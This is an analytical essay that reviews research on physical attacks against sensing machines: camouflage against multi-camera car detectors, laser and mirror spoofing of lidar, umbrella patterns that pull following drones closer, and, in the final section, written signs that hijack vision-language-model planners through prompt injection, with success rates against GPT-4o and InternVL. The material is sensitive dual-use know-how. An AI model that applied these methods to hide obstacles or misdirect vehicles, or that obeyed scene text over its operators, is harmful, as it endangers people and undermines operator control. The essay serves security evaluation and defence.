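Many newer cars combine several cameras into one overhead map of their surroundings, called a bird's-eye view. To fool such a system, a printed pattern has to work from several angles. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size Audi in a printed pattern and photographed it with a rig of six cameras. They then counted how often a detector that had found the car in its normal paint missed it in the pattern.

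The pattern worked 49.6% of the time against the detector it was designed for. Against three others, it worked 51.18% of the time on average, ranging from about 42% to 64%. It is unusual for a pattern to do no worse on average against detectors it wasn't designed for. One of the three was a smaller version of the original detector, but the other two had a different design, and the pattern worked best against one of those.

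So several cameras are no cure in themselves. But this was a hiding attack, and it measured detection alone, with no tracker and no moving car. A miss rate of one half is just the kind of figure that sign memory or a tracker can reduce to almost nothing. The result also concerns the wrong error. Making a dangerous car overlook another vehicle would not stop it. An appearing attack on a bird's-eye-view system would be more to the point, and success at hiding is weak evidence for it. (When the researchers retrained the detectors on pictures of the pattern, much of the lost accuracy came back.)

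Transfer results vary widely. In a small digital experiment with a simple image classifier, Zhang and colleagues cut its accuracy from 73% to 8% when they knew everything about it, and to 18% when they knew nothing. Lack of knowledge weakened that attack only a little, but on the car-park roof it removed almost all of the effect. Part of the gap must come from printing, light and distance, which weaken a pattern before it reaches any detector, and part from carmakers' software, which may differ from public models more than public models differ from one another. But Wang and colleagues could not say why one car was so much more vulnerable than the rest, or why only its stop-sign recognition was affected.

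So nobody can look at an unfamiliar car and predict whether a given pattern will work on it. The second premise fails for hiding attacks on production cars, but it has some support for appearing attacks, based on evidence from two car models and a dashboard.

Attacks seem to transfer better when they rely less on the quirks of one network. Ma and colleagues found that older patterns, made by adjusting an image pixel by pixel, fitted the detector they were designed on too closely, while their own pictures, with natural shapes and textures, carried over to other detectors. An ordinary stop sign needs neither an adversarial pattern nor transfer between networks, because every maker that offers stop-sign recognition trains its software to find that shape. In the memory experiment, showing a normal sign for one second worked every time on three of the four parked cars.

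Holding up a real stop sign is hardly an attack, since the machine perceives it correctly. It also works only while the machine still follows traffic rules, and those rules allow a car that has stopped to drive on once the way is clear.

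## Lidar: phantom obstacles and missing ones

Lidar is an attractive target for an emergency control because driverless cars use it mainly to find solid objects, and even a car that ignores traffic signs will usually brake for a solid object ahead. Researchers have put a false wall into the lidar data of a real vehicle that was driving itself, and the vehicle stopped. None of the camera studies achieved that with a full-size car. But the vehicle had an older lidar, and on newer ones the attack that works best hides real obstacles instead of adding false ones.

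### How lidar measures distance

A lidar finds distance by timing the reflection of each laser pulse. If the round trip takes time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the distance to the object is

*d* = *ct*/2.

The formula divides by two because the light travels to the object and back. Suppose an echo returns after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so the pulse has covered 60 metres and the object is 30 metres away. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

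A basic lidar cannot distinguish a true echo from other light that arrives while the receiver is active, as Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*. It normally keeps only the strongest signal from each direction. A true echo has scattered off a surface and is faint by the time it returns, so a laser aimed straight at the sensor can easily outshine it. The lidar then places a point at whatever distance the false signal's arrival time implies.

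Attackers can use this in two ways. Injection, the lidar version of an appearing attack, may make the car brake for a phantom obstacle, so it is the only one of the two that could help stop a runaway car. Removal, the lidar version of a hiding attack, moves the points of a real obstacle to random distances or out of the sensor's range, so the obstacle loses its shape and the detector misses it. The car may then drive into it.

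Injected points can mislead a machine about where it is instead of making it brake. Many machines work out their position by matching lidar points from one moment to the next. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) showed that false points can corrupt this estimate, even in streets and buildings with plenty of real features to match. They cite an earlier analysis in which an error of 29 centimetres was enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. Their countermeasure compares the lidar's estimate with motion sensors inside the vehicle, which outside light can't affect, and it detected the errors with over 90% accuracy.

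### Nine sensors in the laboratory

For several years, nearly all research on injection used a single lidar model from 2016. Researchers could inject about 200 false points into its data, while a real car close ahead produces roughly 2,000. They made up the difference by exploiting weaknesses in the detector. They also assumed that an attacker could arrange the false points in any shape, which nobody had clearly demonstrated.

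Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested this assumption on three older and six newer lidars in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2024. On the 2016 model, they injected more than 6,000 points, enough to form recognisable outlines of a car and a person. With that many points, an attacker can draw a complete car, so the attack doesn't depend on a weak detector.

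The team reported injection measurements for seven models, and injecting a chosen shape was feasible only on the 2016 model. Another older model fires two pulses at once, so the false points came in pairs at equal distances. The five newer models all had features that prevented an outsider from predicting their pulses. On these the team injected as many points as it could, and the number ranged from 28 to more than 19,000. The count of 28 was low mainly because the team had no laser that matched that sensor's light, so it is a poor guide to how well the sensor would resist a better-equipped attacker.

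A line of research on phantom cars had relied on one lidar product. This weakens the second premise, that an attack works on machines nobody has studied beforehand. A bystander also can't easily tell which lidar is on a car's roof.

### What the two safeguards prevented

The newer sensors use either timing randomization, which varies when the lidar fires, or pulse fingerprinting, which marks the pulses so that the receiver can reject light without the right mark. Manufacturers introduced both to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, and the protection against attackers is a side effect.

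Press accounts of the study make the safeguards look more decisive than the paper does. Japan's science and technology agency, JST, reported that newer sensors could "nullify" attacks synchronized with their pulses. In the universities' press release, carried as Newswise's *autonomous vehicle technology vulnerable to road object spoofing and vanishing attacks*, Sato said that injecting a chosen pattern works only on first-generation systems. Both statements are fair as far as they go, although the paper found it feasible on only one of the two first-generation models it measured. The release added that the team could still make five real cars vanish from a lidar's data. Neither safeguard stopped everything, and they failed in different places:

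| Sensor | Phantom car | Hiding a real car from the detector | Simulated drive with the real car hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model with neither safeguard | Chosen shape feasible | Usually successful | Collision in 10 of 10 runs |
| With timing randomization | No chosen shape, but some detectors report the scattered points as a car | Success 35% lower on average | Collision in 10 of 10 runs |
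| With pulse fingerprinting | No chosen shape demonstrated; calculated success only 3% lower | Success 63% lower on average | No collisions |

(The collision figures are for attacks that began at least 18 metres from the parked car.)

Timing randomization scatters the false points along the line of sight, typically by 1.5 to more than 100 metres, depending on the sensor. Sato and colleagues added points scattered this way to a recorded street scene and ran several detectors on it. Five detector designs trained on the same data reported a phantom car 16% to 34% of the time on average, compared with at least 80% when the points kept their shape.

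Training data made a bigger difference than the design. When one design was trained on five datasets, the attack's average success rate under randomization ranged from 10% to 100%. The two most easily fooled versions could recognise a car from as few as ten points. This helps when a real car is mostly hidden behind a lorry, but it also makes them report a car where there is only scatter. The same two versions were among the hardest to fool by removal.

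Timing randomization helped the detector resist removal attacks but did not prevent crashes. The team simulated a car running Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and driving towards a parked car at 40 kilometres an hour. It crashed as reliably with a randomized sensor as with the old one. In one run the software briefly detected the parked car before the crash, then lost it again. The team nevertheless rates randomization as highly effective against removal and recommends it as a cheap safeguard. That rating makes sense for detectors, but the crashes are a better guide to the safety of the whole vehicle.

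Pulse fingerprinting did much better there. The fingerprinted sensor let through only about a hundred false measurements, and a car is still recognizable with a hundred points missing. The simulated vehicle avoided a collision in all 70 runs under attack.

A hundred *added* points are more of a problem, because designers tune detectors to avoid missing objects. In the team's calculations, a hundred points in the right places were usually enough to produce a phantom car, which is why fingerprinting reduced injection by only 3%. But the calculations assume that the surviving points fall on the shape the attacker chose. The team never produced such a shape on a fingerprinted sensor, and in the laboratory the false points were spread thinly over a wide angle. The 3% figure therefore shows how few points a detector needs to report a car, not that an attacker can make a phantom car appear to a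 fingerprinted lidar.

### A real car at 60 kilometres an hour

The nine-sensor study tested stationary lidars. To affect a moving car, an attacker has to keep a laser on a small, fast-approaching sensor, and earlier researchers had managed this only at walking pace or slower. In February 2025, much of the nine-sensor team returned to the NDSS conference with *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, which describes a test on a private road. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues used equipment that automatically tracked the approaching car from up to 110 metres away.

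They put a newer lidar with timing randomization on the roof of a car, and a person drove it at up to 60 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. At the top speed, the detector missed the pedestrian in 96% of measurements between 30 and 20 metres away, and in all of them farther out. Without the attack, it had detected the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. The team takes 20 metres as the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time. The attack became less reliable at closer range, but by then a car could not have stopped in time.

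Keio University (2025), where several of the researchers work, announced that the team was the first to disable the lidar of a fast-moving vehicle from a long distance. The experiment was limited to four runs at each of six speeds on one straight, flat road, and the percentages count individual measurements within those runs. The 96% describes a detector's output, and the car had no software that could have acted on that output. Still, speed made little difference to the results, which is a good sign that the aiming worked.

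Using a laser to hide an obstacle from lidar is also more worrying than putting a sticker on a stop sign, because the sticker rarely fools the car every time it sees the sign. A laser that follows the sensor can interfere for the whole approach, so the car may never get enough consecutive good measurements to track the obstacle.

The team also tried an improved attack on a fingerprinted sensor. In the laboratory, it removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted area. On the road at 60 kilometres an hour, it hid the pedestrian every time from more than 40 metres away. Between 30 and 20 metres, the success rate fell to 50%.

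Even that 50% probably overstates the attack's effect. Without any attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements at that distance. If "success" means that the detector reported no pedestrian, the attack made no visible difference at the range where it mattered most. Sato and colleagues blame the decline on an equipment fault that they expect can be fixed. They may be right, but tests using a detector that performs this badly without an attack can't show whether they are.

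### A slow car that drove itself

The same paper reports a separate test in which Autoware, a widely used open-source driving program, drove a small development vehicle. The vehicle had an older lidar with neither safeguard.

For the removal test, the team parked an inflatable mock car in the vehicle's path. The vehicle normally stopped seven metres short of the mock car, but under attack it drove into it while travelling at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. For the injection test, the vehicle travelled towards a phantom wall at 15 kilometres an hour, the fastest the site allowed. It stopped in front of the wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued.

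This is direct physical evidence for the first premise, that an attack can change what the machine does. It is also what someone would want from an emergency control, because a person standing nearby stopped the vehicle without access to its software.

However, the paper does not give the number of runs. The detector simply grouped neighbouring points into obstacles and had not been trained to recognise the shape of a wall or a car. The test speed of 15 kilometres an hour is about that of a gentle bicycle ride. The team also injected about a thousand false points in front of the human-driven car at 60 kilometres an hour, roughly at its braking distance and again on the older type of sensor. This shows that false data can reach a fast car, but nobody has yet shown a fast car braking because of it.

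A laser should be more selective than a printed sheet, because its user can aim it at a single car's sensor. But during the experiments, people who might have been exposed to the beam wore protective goggles, which passers-by on an ordinary street would not have.

### Why removal is the wrong effect to be left with

The third premise says that the changed behaviour brings the machine to a safe state. On older lidars, an attacker could choose to create a phantom obstacle or hide a real one. Timing randomization, used in many newer sensors, removes most of the control needed to create a phantom. Hiding an obstacle needs little control, since the attacker only has to corrupt the true measurements, so this more dangerous attack is the one that still works best on those sensors. If a bystander used it on a delivery van heading for a crowd, it could hide the crowd from the van's lidar and keep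 the van from stopping.

A failed attempt at injection may hide real obstacles. When Sato and colleagues tried to inject points into one of the newer sensors, the false points landed at random distances and the shapes of the real objects in the laboratory disappeared. Someone who tried to create a phantom wall but misjudged which sensor the van used could therefore hide whatever was really in front of it. Because a failed attempt can do harm, an unreliable method like this one isn't worth trying.

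A car might still brake if its detector reports random scatter as an object, as some detectors did in the tests with different training data. To count on this, though, the bystander would have to know how the company had trained the detector.

A car might also notice the interference and slow down. Removal leaves a distinctive random pattern in the data, and the road-study team recommends that companies look for it and have a fallback ready. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, cite a detection method that succeeds at least 90% of the time at cruising speed, but note that detection alone doesn't make the car safe, because it still has to slow down or drive to a secure place. If a car did stop for this reason, the maker's fallback would have stopped it, and the laser would only have triggered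 that fallback. Some makers may have built one already. The road-study team warned companies about its results before publication, and acknowledged that private fleets such as Waymo's might have countermeasures. Neither team could test Waymo's lidars, which are not on sale.

### Phantoms made with mirrors

Mirrors can produce phantoms even in newer sensors, which usually resist them. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used mirrors to create phantom obstacles without emitting any light. A mirror can reflect the lidar's pulse to another object and back. The lidar calculates position as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it places a copy of that object behind the mirror, where there may be only open road.

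Neither safeguard helps, because the light is the sensor's own and has the right timing and mark. The team used a lidar from the same product line as one of the newer models in the nine-sensor study. In tests on a real vehicle running Autoware, the phantoms reached the planning software and caused false emergency braking. Mirrors could also hide real objects by sending the pulses away from them.

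For someone looking for an emergency control, this is the most encouraging lidar result because it produces the useful effect on a modern sensor. But somebody has to prepare the scene before the car arrives, and people rarely know where a runaway car will go next. The mirror would also affect other lidar-equipped cars on the same road, whereas a laser can be aimed at a single car.

An attack that makes a car stop suddenly, as an emergency control is meant to do, can also cause an accident. In *MirrorGuard*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) simulated the attack in a closed loop, with Autoware driving the car. Without a defence, the car halted for the phantom in every attack run. When another car was following, it hit the halted car from behind.

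### The countermeasures of 2026

*MirrorGuard*, which appeared in November 2026, mainly describes a defence against an attack from fourteen months earlier. The software looks for large flat surfaces that might be mirrors and checks whether the lidar detects anything behind them. A mirror is opaque, so a pulse travelling in a straight line could not have reached an object there. The phantom also tends to look dim, because its light has lost strength at the mirror twice. If these clues are consistent over several scans, the software deletes the phantom's points before the detector receives them.

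On nine recordings from the real-world attack, the defence removed 96.31% of the phantom's points and kept 99.99% of the genuine ones. In the simulator, the original attack no longer caused a halt or a crash when the defence was on. Bouferroum and colleagues tested it only on recordings and in simulation, and it doesn't address mirrors that hide objects. But it needs no new sensor and runs on an ordinary processor, so a company could add it to cars already on the road with an update. A bystander counting on a mirror would get no warning that the mirror no longer worked.

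Two other projects deal with the removal of obstacles. In October 2026, Nonaka and colleagues at Keio University built a lidar chip with a stronger fingerprint. Existing fingerprints rely only on the timing of pulses, which an attacker who sends enough light will sometimes match by accident. The new design also varies the relative brightness of the pulses, so false light has to match both. If a stray signal had an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each check, it would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of passing both.

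In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, 73% of the lidar's measurements survived the attack, compared with none when the feature was off, and the pedestrian reappeared in the data. The test was only a proof of concept, because the team recorded two scans and applied the brightness check afterwards instead of having the chip do it in real time. It covered only one kind of attack, and Nonaka and colleagues say that attacks which send the lidar's own pulses back to it would need a different defence.

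In April 2026, Yoshida and colleagues tried instead to recover the true echoes after an attack. These echoes still reach the sensor, but a normal lidar keeps only the strongest signal. Many modern lidars receive light from several directions at once, each on its own channel. The attacker's light looks the same in every channel, while true echoes differ depending on what each pulse hit. The team trained a neural network to use this difference to remove the attack signal and reconstruct the scene.

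They trained the network only on artificial data, then tested it on a lidar developed with a major manufacturer, in five stationary scenes and three driving ones. It recovered 92% of the vehicles the attack had erased when the lidar was stationary, and 73% when driving at up to 30.5 kilometres an hour. This is impressive for a problem that many people had thought insoluble, but the method needs the raw signal, which lidars normally discard, and several channels that receive simultaneously. The team did not check how often the network detects nonexistent objects while a car is driving, so it could conceivably cause needless braking itself.

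## Target tracking: drones that misjudge what they follow

A drone that films a cyclist or trails a suspect tracks one target and follows it, whereas a driverless car tracks everything around it. A tracking error can therefore move the drone directly, without first creating a false sign or obstacle. In February 2026, a team from the University of California, Irvine, presented an attack that used such an error to draw three commercial drones towards a person holding a printed umbrella. The team suggested that people might use the attack to defend themselves against a drone that is following them, which is close to what a bystander would want from an emergency control.

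### How a drone keeps its distance

The user marks a person or vehicle on a screen, and the drone's software stores that part of the picture. In each new frame, a neural network called a single-object tracker searches for the best match, normally close to where it last found the target. The network returns a box and a confidence score, but it doesn't need to recognise what is in the box.

The flight controller turns the drone to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and flies forwards or backwards to keep the box the same size. According to Xie, Fakih and colleagues, in *FlyTrap*, the paper from Irvine, this is the most widely used method in practice. It works because distant things look smaller. If a person of height *s* stands at distance *d*, the person's height in the picture is

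*h* = *fs*/*d*,

where *f* depends on the lens. Neither *f* nor *s* changes during the flight, so keeping *h* constant also keeps *d* constant.

Now suppose the tracker draws a box that is only a fraction *r* of the correct height. The controller responds as if the person had walked away, and flies the drone forward until the box is back to its original size. If the drone started at distance *d*₀, this happens when *rfs*/*d* = *fs*/*d*₀, which gives

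*d* = *rd*₀.

If a drone starts 12 metres from a person and the box it draws around the person is half the proper height, the drone will move to 6 metres away, even though the person never moved. A separate distance sensor could reveal the mistake, but Xie and colleagues note that most of these drones rely on cameras, which are cheap and easy to fit.

An error of constant size only makes the drone settle at a shorter distance from its target. To bring the drone from 12 metres to half a metre, a constant error would have to shrink the bounding box to a twenty-fourth of its correct height. In practice, the error has to grow as the drone approaches.

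### Losing a target and misjudging its distance

Many attacks on trackers try to make the software lose its target. Xie and colleagues regard this loss as temporary, because the drone is still in the air and its operator can mark the person on the screen again. Such an attack also falls short of ONR's expectation that a safety system will not reset itself, since a hostile operator could restart the tracking at will.

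When a drone misjudges its distance from the person it is following, the tracker's confidence in the match stays high, so the drone keeps following but comes closer. The person may then be able to catch it in a net or knock it down, which the operator can't undo remotely. A captured drone may also contain evidence of who was flying it.

### Attacks on trackers before 2026

Jia and colleagues found in 2019 that an attack must fool the detector over 98% of the time to affect the tracker, but they also found a way around this requirement. By disturbing the detector's output in as little as one frame, they could make the tracker wrongly record an existing object as moving into or out of a car's path, and the tracker's memory then preserved the error. They altered the images digitally rather than changing a real scene.

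*Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) describes AttrackZone, an attack that uses projected light to move a tracker's box away from the real object. It succeeded in 89% of real-world tests on average when the team prepared the projections in advance, and in 80.8% when a computer generated them on the spot. These averages combine small batches, some with only five attacks.

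Muller and colleagues judged success by whether the box moved in video from the target's camera, and no vehicle acted on the error. They ran the street tests at night, and daylight would have required a much more powerful projector. Half of the failures among the prepared attacks happened because other lights washed out the projection. Most of the attacks moved an obstacle out of the vehicle's path, which could cause a crash. Moving one into the path might stop a car, but they tested this less often. They also showed that a lidar would still detect the object in its true place.

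Other researchers tried to mislead a drone with a printed pattern carried by a second drone. Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues tested the idea on a public neural network and a set of images in *Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023). They expected that it would eventually give an attacker full control of the targeted drone's movements. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues then tested it in real flights in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (2023). Their target was a very small drone whose network estimated a person's position from the camera picture, and they tried to lead it along a curve about a metre wide.

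With only the attacking drone present, the target strayed from the planned path by 0.47 metres on average. With a person there as well, the error was 0.34 metres. When the target was following a person and not under attack, its average distance from the same path was 0.57 metres, so the attack without a person present improved on that by only 10 centimetres. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute the 0.34-metre result to the route the person happened to walk, and say that the person distracted the target from the attacker in the second half of that test.

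The attack affected a real drone's flight but came nowhere near full control of it. The researchers also knew everything about the network, and drag on the printed patterns kept the attacking drone slow.

### Known trackers and a drone carried by hand

The *FlyTrap* team set out specifically to control distance. (Its members include Ningfei Wang and Takami Sato, who led the traffic sign and lidar studies described earlier.) They designed printed umbrellas against four publicly available trackers, with full knowledge of how each worked. For two trackers, they also made an improved version whose effect strengthens as the drone approaches.

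They then tested six pairings of tracker and umbrella from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres. Both improved versions brought the drone within half a metre in every trial. The other four never did, although they nearly always brought it within 6 metres. This fits the arithmetic above, since a constant error shortens the distance but doesn't remove it.

In these trials, an experimenter carried the drone forward instead of flying it, both for safety and to make the distances easier to measure, and stopped when the tracker's box was back to its original size. This reasonably tests whether the tracker's error persists at closer range, but it assumes that a flying drone would respond to the box in the same way, with no other software intervening and no wind. Seven successes in seven trials are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 35%.

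The team also reports that every pairing brought the drone within 9 metres in 100% of trials, which they say is close enough for a person to use a net. This result is weaker than it looks. If the seven starting distances were evenly spaced, four of them were already 9 metres or less, so trials from those distances could hardly have failed.

### Ten flights with each of three drones

The commercial tests are much better evidence, because the drones flew themselves and the researchers did not know how their software worked. They flew each of three models ten times:

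| Drone | Starting distance | Final distance counted as success | Successful flights | Plausible true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 9 m or less | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 m or less | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 0.5 m or less | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | 0.5 m or less | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | 0.5 m or less | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |

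The last column is a 95% interval, the range of true success rates consistent with the results of ten flights. It allows for error in both directions, so it is slightly wider than the one-sided bounds used earlier. An attack that worked in six of ten flights might have a true success rate anywhere from about 25% to 88%, and even 88% is below the 90% that the lowest safety integrity level requires. Only the HoverAir result is compatible with that level, but it is also compatible with a control that fails more than half the time.

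Xie and colleagues call the half-metre outcome a crash. Half a metre is within arm's reach, and in one demonstration the person hit the HoverAir with the umbrella. But both lighter drones also flew at the person fast enough to collide without being hit. The team suspects these two drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's check on the state of the tracker.

The starting distances may explain part of the difference. A drone two metres away needs a fourfold error to come within half a metre, while one at 12 metres needs a twenty-fourfold error. But the Mini 4 Pro halved its distance in only three of its flights, so it seems to have resisted the attack better than the other two.

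A longer version of the paper, *FlyTrap* (2025), describes a control test of whether any open umbrella would have the same effect just by hiding the person. None of the three drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten repeated tests. Other printed umbrellas with similar colours also failed, so the particular design must have mattered.

This is direct evidence that a printed object can change the movements of machines sold to the public. None of the traffic-sign studies showed this for cars. The evidence supports the premise that an attack changes what the machine does about as well as the false wall that stopped a small lidar-guided vehicle. It also covers more machines and gives the number of trials.

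### Drones that nobody has studied

Only one of the printed umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, and it worked on all three. It was not one of the improved versions, which had succeeded in every hand-carried trial.

The likely reason, according to Xie and colleagues, is that the improvement relies on details of a particular tracker, which makes the attack more powerful against that tracker and less useful against the rest. When the team took designs made for one public tracker and tested them digitally on the others, the ordinary designs scored 13.1% on average and the improved ones 4.0%. They acknowledge this trade-off as a limitation but argue that an attacker could buy the same model of drone and work out how its software operates, though a stalker's victim is unlikely to do that.

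The one design that worked on the products also had the best transfer score, an average of 18.2%, yet it moved an unfamiliar drone in six or eight flights out of ten. The score is strict because it averages results over a range of thresholds for how much the box must shrink and how confident the tracker must be. A design that always halved the box, and so halved the drone's distance, might score only about 50%. The digital tests identified the best design but gave little idea of how often it would work in the air.

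The three successful attacks also don't show that most drones are vulnerable. The drones came from only two makers, and with no failures in three trials, the usual 95% confidence bound means that up to 63% of models could still be immune.

A ready-made umbrella would also have to work for a buyer and a place that were not in its training videos. In digital tests on the trackers the team had designed the umbrellas for, the improved version scored 53.6% on average with people and places from those videos, but 34.0% with a new person in a new place. A new place alone did not lower the score. The drop is moderate, but it would add to the losses from an unfamiliar tracker.

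Distance is another limit. The attack worked well up to about 20 metres, which is as far as ordinary consumer drones usually follow a person. It sometimes worked at 30 or 40 metres. The longer version of *FlyTrap* mentions police drones whose zoom cameras can track a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, so far that someone on the ground might not know the drone was there.

The attack also requires the drone to be following the person who holds the umbrella. It does nothing against a manually piloted drone or one flying to a fixed position, and a bystander couldn't use it to protect someone else.

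*Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack with a similar success rate in flight, but its method would be less useful in an emergency. The attack used sound to disturb the stabilised camera mount of a commercial drone, so that the drone's tracker switched from one person to another. This worked in 60% of in-flight trials, and in another 20% the tracker lost its target altogether. The paper's overall success rate of 95.5% is higher because ten of the eleven results it averages come from bench tests, in which the drone wasn't flying.

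Before the flights, Li and colleagues attached a device to the drone, and they had already studied an identical camera mount. In bench tests, they also tried a version that did not touch the drone, but it worked only at very close range. Someone who can attach a device to a drone before takeoff could presumably stop it from taking off.

### Three checks for inconsistency

To block an attack like *FlyTrap*, makers could add software that checks whether the tracker's output makes sense. Researchers have published several such checks, mostly for cars, and Xie and colleagues tested three of them.

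PercepGuard examines the shape and movement of the box over the last ten frames, and raises an alarm if they don't look like those of a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with the output of a separate detector and with an estimate of the person's posture. The team tested both on recorded video, first with the original attack and then with versions they had adapted to get past each check:

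| Alarm rate | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Normal following | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| Original attack | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| Adapted attack | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The adapted attack almost completely defeated PercepGuard. The result against VOGUES is less clear, since VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time. The team counts this as a success because an ordinary umbrella set off even more alarms. That is a fair criticism of VOGUES, since so many false alarms would be a nuisance in the rain. But its designers built it for software that tracks many objects at once, and the Irvine team had to modify it and rebuild one part that was not public. A manufacturer could probably tune it better for a drone that follows one person.

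VisionGuard monitors the machine's own motion for abrupt changes. In a simulation, it raised no alarm during the attack at any setting the team tried, including some that caused false alarms during normal following. The team points out that a single-object tracker moves its box smoothly even when it is wrong, so the drone flies smoothly too. The test used just one attack and one normal flight, each about 13 seconds long.

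The adapted attack is the right one to test in security research, because a serious attacker would adapt. But adapting the attack requires detailed knowledge of both the tracker and the check. A person facing an unfamiliar drone would have something more like the original attack, which triggered PercepGuard 61% of the time and VOGUES 89%. So the checks could still foil the attack when a non-expert tries it, even if they protect poorly against experts.

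An alarm might even help the person if the maker had programmed the drone to stop following when one went off. Xie and colleagues measured only the alarms, not what a drone would do next.

### A collision instead of a halt

This attack brings the drone towards the person it is endangering instead of stopping it. In one recorded flight, the Mini 4 Pro moved forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5, a combined speed of about 20 kilometres an hour. The attack ends safely only if the person catches the drone or it crashes without hurting anyone.

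Many people would accept that risk with an ultra-light camera drone to get rid of a stalker. But the paper's hostile uses also include drones that carry explosives or weapons, and drawing one of those closer would be a terrible idea. A person on the ground may not be able to tell what a drone is carrying.

Partial success isn't much use either. A drone that moves from 12 metres away to 8 and stays there is still following and filming, unless the person catches it with a net. The team demonstrated one such capture with the Mini 4 Pro, but the 60% success rate measures only how often the drone came within range. If the net worked 80% of the time, the chance of catching the drone would be 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

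A failed attempt is probably less dangerous here than with lidar, where it can hide real obstacles from a car. If the drone ignores the umbrella, the person is mostly no worse off than before. Trying the attack against a small drone could therefore be reasonable when nothing else is available, though nobody should rely on it.

The attack should also be fairly selective because an umbrella, unlike a false stop sign, should affect only a machine that is already tracking the person behind it. In a video the team tested, another person walked close by and the tracker's box stayed on the umbrella. This is encouraging, but the team added the umbrella digitally and describes only this one case, so it doesn't show how often the tracker would ignore a passer-by.

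Selecting the right drone doesn't ensure that the right people use the attack. In announcing the research, UC Irvine (2026) said that people being stalked could use the technique against a harassing drone, and that criminals could use it to evade police drones. It also mentioned drones that patrol borders. The umbrella works the same way against all of these drones, so the police have as much reason as a stalker to want the weakness fixed.

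Xie and colleagues told DJI and HoverAir about the attack before publishing. They finished all their drone experiments by 22 December 2025, so their success rates apply to the software of that time. Either company could have changed its tracker in an update since then.

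## Written signs and machines guided by language models

The tracker in a camera drone can follow a person without being able to read, but some newer robots and experimental cars make decisions using a language model that can read. A person might try to stop one of these machines by holding up a written sign. The sign would not need a specially designed pattern, and the same words might work on every model that understands English. This would support the second premise, that an attack works on machines nobody has studied. However, the sign may also stop machines that are doing no harm.

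### How a sign becomes a command

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes pictures and text together and replies in text. When one serves as a robot's planner, the software sends it the latest camera picture and the operator's instruction. The model replies with a plan or a short command such as "brake", and ordinary control software carries it out. In simplified notation, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe the process as

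*y* = *f*(*v*(*I*), *t*(*p*)),

where *I* is the picture and *p* is the operator's instruction. The functions *v* and *t* turn both into numbers of the same kind, and *f* combines them to produce the reply *y*.

The words on a sign in the picture reach *f* through *v*, while the operator's words reach it through *t*. The formula doesn't give the operator's words priority. The model has to learn in training to treat the operator's words as orders and the sign's words as part of the scene, and it often learns this imperfectly. Security researchers call the resulting weakness prompt injection, in which text that a model should treat as information acts as an instruction.

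A written command can misdirect a machine even when its model interprets the scene correctly, whereas a sticker that hides a stop sign works by making the detector get the scene wrong. In one of the *CHAI* tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly described an obstacle ahead and the risk of a collision, then told the vehicle to go forward because of a command on a sign. *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result on a larger scale. In the 1,105 trials in which a paper note changed a model's plan, the model's explanation mentioned the note 99.9% of the time. A model's explanation may not be the true cause of its answer, but it does show that the model had read the note. A written command therefore doesn't quite fit the definition of a physical adversarial attack, because the machine perceives the sign correctly but errs about whose orders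 to follow.

If someone writes the name of one object on another, a vision-language model may report the wrong object, even though the label contains no instruction. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, cites a benchmark in which such labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

### Command hijacking on drones, cars and a small vehicle

Burbano's team, from the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University, studied how signs could take over a machine's decisions. They tested two models, GPT-4o and the much smaller open model InternVL, on three tasks: choosing a safe roof for a drone's emergency landing, deciding what a car should do at a crossing, and finding a particular patrol car from a police drone. A program searched for effective wording and colours by trying signs on the target model and keeping those that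 worked. The team then tested the signs on pictures that the program had not used.

The researchers also tested printed signs on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle parked in its way. They photographed the scene with the vehicle's camera, in different light and from different positions, and counted how often the model's command changed from stopping to going ahead.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
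|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the patrol car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small vehicle, sign beside the route | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

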